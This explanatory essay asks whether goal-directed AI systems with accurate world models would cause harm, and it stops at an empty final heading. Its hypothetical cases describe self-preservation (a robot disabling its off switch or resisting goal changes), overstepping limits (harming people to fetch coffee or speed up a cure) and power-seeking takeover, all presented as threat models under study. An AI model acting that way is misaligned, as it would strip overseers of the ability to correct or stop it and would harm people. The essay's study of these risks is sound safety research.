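# Would goal-directed AI systems with accurate world models change the world in harmful ways?

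## The question and the argument behind it

A world model is an AI system's internal representation of its surroundings and of how different actions would change them. It is accurate when its predictions come close to what would happen. A system is goal-directed when it chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects them to bring about. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what a goal-directed system with an accurate world model would do. Some expect serious harm unless its designers take particular care. Others think that a machine that understood the world well enough would also understand why it should not do harm, or that a machine can know a great deal about the world without having any goals.

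### A robot that fetches coffee

The usual illustration comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American in 2016, he imagined a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has no built-in survival instinct, but it can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so the instruction alone gives it a reason to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. In Russell's lecture slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, the same reasoning leads the robot to disable the switch and use a Taser on the other Starbucks customers.

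Suppose that the robot values delivered coffee at 1 and every other outcome at 0, and that its world model puts the chance of someone switching it off on the way at 5 per cent. A plan's expected utility is the value the robot places on each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and added up, so going straight to the counter has an expected utility of 0.95. If the model predicts that disabling the switch first always works and doesn't hinder the delivery, that plan has an expected utility of 1. A robot that picks the plan with the highest expected utility will therefore disable the switch, and it would do the same if the chance of a shutdown were one in a million.

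A system's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. The robot's policy is to take the plan that scores highest, and scoring plans requires both a model and a goal. If its model didn't include the off switch, the robot would have no reason to disable it, however much it valued coffee. Even a perfect model would give the robot no way to score plans if it had no goal. Coffee is the robot's final goal, an outcome it pursues for its own sake, while disabling the switch is an instrumental goal, which it pursues only because that helps it get coffee.

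Russell put the case more formally in a 2019 online exchange, which a reader collected as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent picks actions and the world responds with fixed probabilities. The agent's only reward comes from coffee, a human has some chance of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Under the best policy, the agent presses the button. The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that real people would retaliate, or would build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robot. He has a point about real settings. In the example above, if the model predicted a 10 per cent chance that tampering with the switch would get the robot stopped for good, tampering would score 0.9 and the robot would leave the switch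 alone.

Russell, though, claimed only that an agent can come to behave this way without hatred, love of power or a survival instinct. The arithmetic supports that claim, but it doesn't show how often the real world resembles his toy problem.

The plan also depends on the robot being sure what it is for. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, considered a robot that tries to do what is valuable for a person without knowing exactly what that is. It has three options. It can act at once, which is worth some unknown amount *U* to the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait, leaving the switch in the person's hands. A rational person lets the plan go ahead if *U* is positive and presses the switch if *U* is negative, so waiting is worth the expected value of whichever is larger, *U*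 or 0:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The right-hand side is the value of the better of the other two options, and waiting is never worth less than that. If the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that *U* is 1 and a 40 per cent chance that it is −1, acting at once is worth 0.2 and waiting is worth 0.6. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its switch working.

The robot has less reason to wait as it becomes more certain. If it is sure that *U* is 1, it gains nothing by waiting. If it also expects the person to press the switch by mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth 0.9 and acting is worth 1, so it will act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise states that a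 robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what a person wants and knows the person to be irrational.

This complicates the hope that accuracy will bring safety. A robot that learns how the world works also learns what people want and how often they err, and in this model both can weaken its reason to leave the off switch alone. Disabling the switch may do little harm if the robot really does know what people want, but if it is confident and wrong, it has bypassed the people who could have corrected it.

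### Harm as an aim, a means and a side effect

A harmful change here means one that seriously damages people's lives or their control over their future. Including control makes the definition cover cases where nobody is killed. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that a machine nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

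A person might deliberately give a system a destructive goal, and the system might carry it out. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, said in the same exchange that threats to humanity's existence "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell's argument is about systems that nobody designed to hurt people, and he rejects the Hollywood idea that machines spontaneously turn evil.

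Such a system might still harm people as a means to its goal. Russell, quoted in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), imagined a machine that people ask to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has induced tumours in every living person, because testing its compounds on everyone is the fastest route to a cure. It harms people because it needs them for the trials, not out of hostility, much as the coffee robot needs the other customers out of the queue.

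Harm can also be a side effect that contributes nothing to the plan. Russell compares this to what economists call externalities, such as air pollution, where a system optimising an objective damages something the objective leaves out. An agent might foresee the damage in detail and go ahead anyway, because foresight changes its choice only if its goal gives the damage some weight.

Ignorance can also cause harm. Russell describes a domestic robot that cooks the family cat for dinner because it does not recognise that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. A better world model would prevent this, provided the robot already aims to do what the family wants. Better knowledge of human bodies would only help the cancer machine run better trials.

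### The argument in five premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad restates, has six steps. It begins with whether people will be able to build powerful goal-directed systems and have reasons to do so, and it ends with whether humanity's loss of power would be a catastrophe. To isolate the part that accurate knowledge plays, it helps to suppose that such a system exists and ask what it would do. The argument then runs:

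1. The system models the world accurately.
2. It chooses actions for their effects on the world.
3. Accurate knowledge does not by itself give it good goals.
4. For most goals, more power helps, and an accurate model shows this.
5. The system would pursue power far enough to do serious harm.

Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. The third premise draws on what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The fourth draws on instrumental convergence, the claim that certain goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, are useful for achieving a wide range of final goals.

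The third premise leaves open the possibility that designers could give a system good goals in some other way, so the argument is about what happens if they fail to. The coffee robot illustrates the first four premises on a small scale. It illustrates the fifth much less well, because a café robot that can't be switched off would do little harm.

People in this debate often cite a larger example, the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) described a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. By superintelligence he meant a machine that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. It resists any attempt to change its goal and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits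 the first mention to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a machine whose internal processes settled on a goal that nobody gave it, which more careful orders would not prevent. Many readers had taken the story to be about a machine that follows a foolish order.

A modest goal may not be enough to avoid the problem. LeCun pointed out that the coffee robot's reason to preserve itself ends once it has delivered the coffee. But Bostrom noted that an agent whose goal is to make only 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep gathering resources to check and recheck the count, so long as no other action had a higher expected utility. This requires an agent that maximises without limit and for which the extra checking has no relevant downside, which is a lot to assume.

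### Who accepts the argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave one of the first full statements of the argument. In *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), he argued against the assumption that a machine with harmless goals will be harmless. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he applied this to a chess robot that resists being unplugged, copies itself onto other machines and steals resources. But he later wrote, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), that he had seen no evidence that giving machines goals in line with human values is extremely hard.

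Bostrom, a philosopher, connects the argument to accuracy most directly. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he holds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goals. In his account, whether the agent harms people depends on whether it predicts that doing so would serve those goals. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi may cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields more digits, but would destroy them if it came to predict that this would yield more.

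Russell accepts that the argument holds for machines that optimise a fixed objective, a design he calls the standard model of AI. He thinks designers can avoid the problem by building machines that remain uncertain about what people want, like the robot in the off-switch game.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares hold the strongest version of this view. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the danger comes from indifference. They expect almost any intelligence that understands its environment and its own place in it well enough to want resources without sharing them. The research leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares runs, puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

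### Where critics break it

Some critics dispute the second premise, arguing that a system could be a pure predictor, which estimates what is true or will happen and does not choose its outputs for their effects. MIRI replies that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour. The philosopher Thorstad mentions a related doubt, that expected-utility maximisation may describe artificial agents poorly.

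Against the third premise, Thorstad cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who stress that language models show a high degree of moral understanding and so are less prone to exploit a badly worded request. Thorstad tried Russell's cancer case on GPT-4o, asking whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The test is suggestive, but a model's answer to a question about such a plan does not show what an agent would do while carrying out a goal.

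LeCun can accept the third premise and still reject the conclusion, because he expects people to supply the good goals. He argued that leaving safeguards out of a powerful machine's objective would be like building cars without brakes, and that designers could add new terms to the objective when problems came up. Russell replied with the example of Facebook, LeCun's employer. By LeCun's account, Facebook had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years before, and Russell took this as proof that capable people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. The example also supports LeCun's point that designers can correct an objective, since Facebook changed this one.

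LeCun and Zador also dispute the fourth premise. In the article that started the exchange, they wrote that intelligence does not generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do". Taken literally, this misses Russell's point, because his argument doesn't require such a drive. LeCun's better objection is that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones. He gives the example of orangutans, which are intelligent but not social and do not try to dominate.

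Thorstad mainly disputes the fifth premise. He accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Showing that an artificial agent would seek power in ways that harm humanity requires showing that none of its other values would stop it. The examples of the coffee robot and the paperclip maximiser cannot be used to show this, because their inventors gave each agent only one thing to value.

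## What makes a world model accurate

The first premise of the argument is that the system models the world accurately. A model has to be about something before it can be right or wrong. Philosophers have argued for decades over what makes an inner state, such as a pattern of activity in a brain or a neural network, about one thing and not another. Machine learning researchers mostly work without an answer, and apply the word "representation" to any internal encoding that a network can use. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this as a sensible engineering term but object when people go from using it to making claims about how well large models capture reality.

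Philosophers often test a theory of representation by asking whether it allows for mistakes. The same test applies here. If nothing could count as a system getting the world wrong, calling its model accurate would be meaningless.

### Causes and functions

One family of theories explains representation in terms of causes. A tree normally adds a ring each year, so twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree was twelve years old when it died. In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske based a theory of mental content on this kind of information. In his later formulation, a state indicates that something is true if it is true and the state guarantees it under suitable background conditions.

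Thoughts are often false, but indication never is, because smoke indicates a fire only if there is a fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the difficulty with an example. Suppose dogs normally cause a certain pattern of activity in an animal's brain, and one evening a fox in poor light causes it. We would naturally say that the animal mistook the fox for a dog. But if the pattern is about whatever causes it, it is about dogs or foxes, and the animal was right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem.

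Counting only the causes at work while the animal was learning doesn't solve the problem, because a fox in poor light would have triggered the pattern then too. Fodor himself proposed that foxes trigger the pattern only because dogs do, while dogs would trigger it even if foxes didn't. Critics replied that drugs or electrodes could trigger it whether or not dogs did. No solution is generally accepted.

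Dretske later added the idea of function. A state can have the function of indicating something and fail to indicate it, just as a damaged organ can fail to do its job. He applied this to ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they need to be. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets seem to have made a mistake if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske thought the bacteria were too simple to settle the matter.

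Ruth Millikan, another philosopher, settles such cases by looking at how a creature uses the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that her theory treats every representation as a message from a producer to a consumer. The message is about whatever had to be true for consumers to benefit from it in the past. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the splash means danger, and a splash when there is no danger is a false alarm. Dretske's theory requires the signal to be reliable, but Millikan's requires only that it was right often enough to benefit the beavers that responded. Similarly, a frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things, but the state that triggers the flick represents food, because only food kept earlier frogs alive. A frog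 that snaps at a drifting speck of dirt has therefore mistaken it for food.

Millikan's theory handles error well, but it can give odd answers about what a creature's brain state represents. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives them a brain state that red things trigger. The kimu enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of predators, though it seems more natural to say that the kimu see red and like it.

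Networks have no evolutionary history, which raises a further problem for theories that rest on evolution. In Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of a human being. The duplicate has no evolutionary history either, so on a strictly evolutionary theory its brain states are about nothing. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's reply that states can also acquire functions when a system learns from feedback. Training a network looks like a process of this kind, because it strengthens the internal states that improve performance. If so, what a network represents depends partly on what its training rewarded.

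### Maps

The structural account starts from maps. The marks on a city map are arranged in the same pattern as the streets, so a visitor can use the map to find the way to the station. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) argue in *Structural representations* that brains contain something similar. In a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, certain cells fire when the rat is in certain places, and the pattern of which cells fire together resembles the layout of those places. There is some evidence that these cells fire in sequence while the rat plans a route. The more an experimenter distorted the pattern, the worse the rat should get at finding food in its maze.

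Misrepresentation on this account comes in degrees. A map is inaccurate to the extent that its layout differs from the territory's, and that difference explains why its user gets lost. The account also suits planning, because a traveller can use a map to think about next week's trip or a route she will never take, whereas the metal strip in a thermostat only reacts to the current temperature. Users can also discover errors in a map, which *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* lists among the reasons for treating maps as the standard case of representation.

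But matching structures are common, and a match alone doesn't settle what a map is a map of. A photograph of one identical twin resembles the other just as closely. A poor map of one town might happen to fit another town better, but it is still a poor map of the first town if its owner is using it to find her way there. Defenders of the account therefore require that the system exploit the match, meaning that it succeeds at some task because the structures match, which makes the account depend on function again.

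A map doesn't need to show everything in the territory to be useful, and beyond some point, more resemblance can make a model less useful. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski point out that a very detailed inner model takes more time and memory to use, and that a model that fits past data too closely predicts new cases worse.

### A model of what actions do

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, has a more precise notion. Suppose the world is in state *s* and the agent takes action *a*. The world then moves to a next state *s*′ with probability P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as any estimate of these probabilities, written P̂, whose error never exceeds some limit ε:

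|P̂(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) − P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)| ≤ ε

For the coffee robot, *s* might be the start of its trip with the switch working, *a* might be going straight to the counter, and *s*′ might be the state in which someone has switched it off. The true probability of that outcome in the earlier example was 0.05. The model predicts only one step ahead, but the robot can chain predictions together to evaluate longer plans if each state's description includes everything relevant to what happens next.

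A world model with a small ε can still be badly wrong about rare events, including disastrous ones. If ε is 0.01, a model can assign zero probability to an accident that happens one time in 200 and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues' proof that sufficiently capable agents must contain a world model has a similar limit, because an imperfect agent can meet its conditions without ever having learned some rare transitions.

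Even a perfect set of probabilities leaves some causal questions open. Suppose a warning light and a siren always come on together. A model could give the exact chance that each available action sets off both without showing whether the light triggers the siren or the siren triggers the light. A robot using this model could pursue any goal in that building, and would need the missing knowledge only if somebody rewired the alarm. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

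### Three kinds of accuracy

Researchers also use "world model" more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) applies the term to models that predict the next observation, models that represent the state of the environment, and models that predict the results of actions. A system can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others.

A model that predicts the next observation estimates what its sensors will show, given what they have shown so far. It can learn this from video, with no information about who did what. Suppose a café door opens in 30 per cent of the clips because somebody pushes it. A model trained only on these clips will correctly give a 30 per cent chance that the door opens next. But a robot deciding whether to push needs to know that the door will open if it pushes and stay shut if it doesn't. As Zhu explains, a model that ignores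 actions averages over whatever people did in the data.

Tracking the present state means inferring it from observations. Suppose the robot thinks the barista is equally likely to be at the counter or in the back room. It then hears the coffee grinder, which it would hear 80 per cent of the time if the barista were at the counter and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the barista is at the counter rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or about 89 per cent. A robot could be excellent at this and still be unable to predict what would happen if it knocked over the grinder.

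The definition from reinforcement learning requires a model to predict the effects of actions, which is hardest for actions that nobody has tried. The prediction for an ordinary trip to the counter can be checked against thousands of earlier trips. If no robot has ever disabled its off switch, the prediction for that action has to be based on other knowledge, such as how switches work and how people react. Accuracy on familiar actions is therefore only weak evidence that the model will predict untried ones correctly.

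Small errors also add up over a long plan. If each step of a forecast is right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all the steps in a 100-step forecast will be right only about 37 per cent of the time.

A system can score highly on prediction without having an accurate world model. Many systems compress their observations into a short internal code and learn to predict the next code. Zhu notes that a system which compresses everything into the same code will predict the next one perfectly, but its code will contain no information about what it observed. Designers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

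### What researchers have found inside trained networks

The best-known early evidence comes from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate model, to read a particular property from a network's internal activity. *From Tokens to States* (2026) summarises later work in which a probe could read the full board position from the Othello network with more than 99 per cent accuracy.

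A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's internal board and found that this affected its behaviour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites this result but warns against concluding from decoding alone that a network uses the information. Richens and colleagues mention another weakness of probes. Because researchers train the probe to find a particular property, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, in the probe or divided between them. The intervention makes the Othello result fairly strong evidence that the network tracked the present state of a small, fully specified world.

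A 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues found that a network predicted routes through city streets well, even though the street map implicit in its predictions was incoherent. A network can learn which turns follow one another on common journeys without fitting the streets into a single consistent layout. It will then appear to have an accurate map until a usual route is blocked. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites the study as evidence that such knowledge is fragile when the structure of a problem changes.

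Language models have to learn about a much larger world from text. Researchers have found that the Llama-2 models encode places and dates in order, so that activity for one event falls between activity for earlier and later ones. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) also describes a modest but statistically significant match between the internal states of some older models and the similarities between colours. Williams doesn't think such matches are enough to show that a model represents the world. The model's states may match the structure of language, which in turn matches the structure of the world, and the match with language alone may explain the model's success.

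Williams discusses a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which a clever octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable and learns the patterns in two islanders' messages well enough to impersonate one of them. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot know what messages about coconuts mean. Williams thinks that whether language models are in the same position is an open empirical question. They could represent the real world if they match it and succeed at some task because they use that match, though it is hard to see what that task would be for a system that deals only in text. This is less of a worry for a system that also controls a browser or a robot, because its success depends on what happens outside the text.

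Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that different models' internal encodings grow more alike as the models improve because they are all coming to represent the same reality. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 reply by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that larger models offer more chances for accidental correlations. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though more modest, local ones remained. Similarity between models is therefore weak evidence that any of them is accurate.

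Other recent work examines whether models use the information they encode. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) mentions an argument that a model's internal representations may not be available to it for later predictions. The title indicates that worked examples in the prompt can help. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) examines language models that proposed impossible actions, lost track of the state of a problem or looked only a few steps ahead. One would expect these failures from a system that doesn't keep an updated picture of its surroundings, although the paper doesn't claim that they apply to all language models. It also describes extracting a working simulator from a written description of an environment and then planning with it, which suggests that text can contain enough information about the effects of actions for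 planning.

Zhu judged in October 2026 that ordinary training on text doesn't guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions. Developers can improve those predictions by training models further on records of actions and their results, as several groups have done for agents that use the web.

Video models can produce convincing scenes, and some now let a user move through a generated world in real time. Looking right is a form of accuracy about observations, but a model can have it and still get the physics wrong. In June 2025 Meta published IntPhys 2, a test made of pairs of videos that match until one breaks a physical rule. People score close to 100 per cent, while Meta's own video model, V-JEPA 2, did little better than chance in many conditions. Models that learn from video alone also have the café-door problem. Zhu notes that they may predict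 some futures that no available action could bring about. Developers try to address this by adding a smaller set of recordings that include the actions.

### The questions that matter for harm

No single score can capture how accurate a world model is, because a model can be right about some questions and wrong about others. A diagram of an underground railway shows accurately which stations connect but not how far apart they are. Zhu suggests that an agent's errors about situations its own policy leads it into may matter more than larger errors elsewhere. For example, a robot can serve coffee well even if its model is badly wrong about astronomy.

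The argument about harm depends most on how accurately a system predicts the effects of its actions. Most of the plans that worry Russell and Bostrom have never been carried out by a machine, so a system could have an excellent record on everyday tasks but predict the effects of a drastic plan poorly. The plan might then fail, or the system might try something that a better model would have ruled out.

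Many of those effects depend on how people respond. The coffee robot left its switch alone when it expected a 10 per cent chance that tampering would get it stopped for good. Suppose the true chance is 10 per cent but the robot estimates 3 per cent. It then calculates a score of 0.97 for tampering and 0.95 for going straight to the counter, so it tampers with the switch. The error of seven percentage points reverses its decision, even if the rest of its model is correct.

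An accurate world model also has to include the system itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested one part of this by planting concepts in the internal states of language models. The models could sometimes notice a planted concept and name it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, generally did best, but the ability was highly unreliable and depended on context.

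However, a language model that is a poor judge of its own internal states can still learn about its situation from text, including that it is a program running on machines that people can shut down. The coffee robot's reasoning requires only this knowledge of its situation.

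## What makes a system goal-directed, and why that takes a world model

The argument's second premise is that the system chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. Without this, a robot that knows about its off switch has no reason to disable it. The premise is harder to establish for a real machine than for an imaginary one, which its inventor can define as a maximiser. Researchers can observe a real machine's behaviour and sometimes inspect its inner workings, but philosophers disagree about which of the two determines whether it has a goal.

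### Goals as predictions and goals as causes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an influential account in *True Believers*. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if you can reliably predict what it does by assuming that it has them and acts sensibly on them. He called this strategy the intentional stance. Suppose you are playing against a chess computer and want to predict its next move. You could try to work it out from the electrical state of the circuits (the physical stance) or from the text of the program (the design stance), but neither is practical in the middle of a game. It works much better to assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will play a sensible move.

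Realists think there is more to having a goal. Dennett said that they treat a belief like a virus, which a person either has or doesn't, and about which observers can only make educated guesses from outside. He compared the rival position to judging whether someone has style or talent. Donald Davidson gave the standard realist account in 1963. Someone who wants a drink and believes a vending machine will supply one puts in a coin because the desire and the belief together cause her to. On this account, a system has a goal only if something inside it represents the outcome and helps to produce the behaviour.

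The desire and belief also have to cause the behavior in the right way. Suppose a guest plans to distract a party by dropping a glass, and the plan makes him so nervous that the glass slips from his hand. His desire and belief caused the glass to fall, but he didn't drop it on purpose. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition that excludes such cases.

The dispute matters for safety because engineers might find a dangerous goal before the system acts on it, but only if goals are inner states. If a goal is just a good way of predicting behaviour, they have to see the behaviour first.

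A thermostat is the usual hard case for Dennett. One can say that it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees Fahrenheit, wanted the room to be at 65 and thought that closing the switch would help. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of those cases and only those. Saying that it wants food therefore captures a pattern that a mechanical description would miss. A thermostat fails this condition because one mechanism, the bending of a metal strip, explains every case.

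*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses a test that is easier to apply. A system is an agent if it would change its behaviour if it knew that the consequences of its actions had changed. A thermostat fails this test. If an electrician connected its switch to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it would go on closing the switch whenever the room was cold and make the room colder, while a person working the same switch would soon stop.

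A typical chess program passes this test within the game of chess. It has a model of how each move changes the board, a formula that scores positions and a search that looks for moves leading to high scores. If a programmer changes the rule for how knights move, the program will choose different moves, because it recalculates where each move leads. If the programmer instead reverses the sign of the scoring formula, the program will use the same model to look for moves that lead to a loss. But the model contains nothing outside the board, so the search cannot consider actions such as distracting the opponent.

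In the argument about harm, a system is goal-directed if it chooses actions because of their expected outcomes. This definition includes the chess program and excludes the thermostat. Language models are harder to classify because nobody wrote out the steps they follow. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance is the best tool available for explaining what they do. Even if it is, its usefulness may not show that a model will keep pursuing the same outcome in new circumstances.

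### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They start with a supposed utility function, which is a rule that gives each outcome a value, and ask how much better it predicts the system's actions than random guessing does. For a single decision with *k* possible actions, the score is

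max over π′ of E[log π′(*D*) − log(1/*k*)]

Here *D* is the action the system takes, and E is the average over what it actually does. Each π′ is a policy predicted from the utility function for some level of success. MacDermott and colleagues choose the most random policy that reaches each level, so that they assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and how well it achieves it. When there are several decisions, they add the scores.

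Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and then runs one way. Suppose it runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and its average logarithm is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 yields log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally predictable from the cheese's position.

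A system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. By this measure, a football fan shouting at the television is not pursuing a win, however much he wants one. Scores are also lower for easier goals, because when many policies would succeed by accident, success is weak evidence that the system was aiming at anything. In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the region that counted as the goal, and the score of the best policy for reaching it fell.

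A faultless thermostat that chooses between "on" and "off" would score 0.69, the same as the faultless mouse. The thermostat and the person at the switch behave differently only after the electrician's visit, and the measure covers only the conditions in which researchers observed the system. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that a true goal might be one that still predicts behaviour after conditions change, but they leave the idea for later work.

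The score also depends on which outcomes the researchers think to measure. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be uninformative. A system could also get a low score while being strongly directed at something nobody measured, so a low score is poor evidence that a system has no goals.

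Researchers may not be able to tell from even a good score whether they have found an agent's final goal or an instrumental one. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent's decisions affect its target only through some intermediate step, the agent scores at least as high for that step as for the target. If a robot can get coffee only by reaching the counter, it will appear at least as strongly directed at the counter as at the coffee, and an observer could easily mistake reaching the counter for its final goal. The theorem is also useful in practice, because an agent with goals for next week will already show goal-directed behaviour about tomorrow.

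Incompetence can look like a lack of goals too. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, Everitt and colleagues asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. A model could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy, so a reliable estimate took several. The researchers first tested how well each model could estimate a block's height when that was the whole task, then calculated how tall its towers would be if it fully used that ability. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres, full use of the model's measuring ability would give 17, and its towers average 16.5.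 Its goal-directedness is then 0.75, because it gains 1.5 of the possible 2 centimetres over random choices. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

Most of the eight models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, often because they stopped measuring too soon when the measuring was part of a larger job. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the distinction between ability and effort still applies to those systems. Everitt and colleagues also point out that people often want less than full goal-directedness. For example, they may want a system to make money, but not by fraud.

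### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and examined its internals. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, a text picture of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They compared each move with the best available one. The model could see the whole grid, so missing information couldn't explain a wrong move.

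The model made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. We would expect this if the model were responding to the task and not to familiar-looking pictures.

Arghal and colleagues then added a locked door and a key. The model needed the key to get through the door, so fetching it was an instrumental goal. In all 100 runs, it collected the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. A third maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key.

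A system that chose every move only to reach its goal would not detour for a useless key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and did not always suppress that association. If they are right, its behaviour was partly goal-directed and partly habitual. The habit could be mistaken for an instrumental goal, because in the maze with the door both would lead the model to the same square.

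To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained probes to read the contents of each square from its internal activity. The probes were right about 70 per cent of the time, and up to 76 per cent on 11 by 11 grids. The resulting maps usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but showed the walls only vaguely. After the model had finished reasoning, other probes identified its next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions.

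The model's decoded maps help explain its mistakes. On average, 82.5 per cent of its moves were the best available according to its own map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the map. Some of those matches must be coincidence, because there are only four directions. Still, in many of these cases the model may have been trying to reach the goal with a bad map, though an observer who saw only the wrong moves might conclude that it wasn't trying to.

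Probes can clearly read this map from GPT-OSS-20B, but it remains uncertain whether the model uses the map to choose its moves. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in a single layer at the points where their probes had read the map, the model's behaviour didn't change. They could change its moves only by altering all the layers at once, at certain places in the text. The Othello network described earlier passed a more direct test of this kind.

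### What behaviour leaves open
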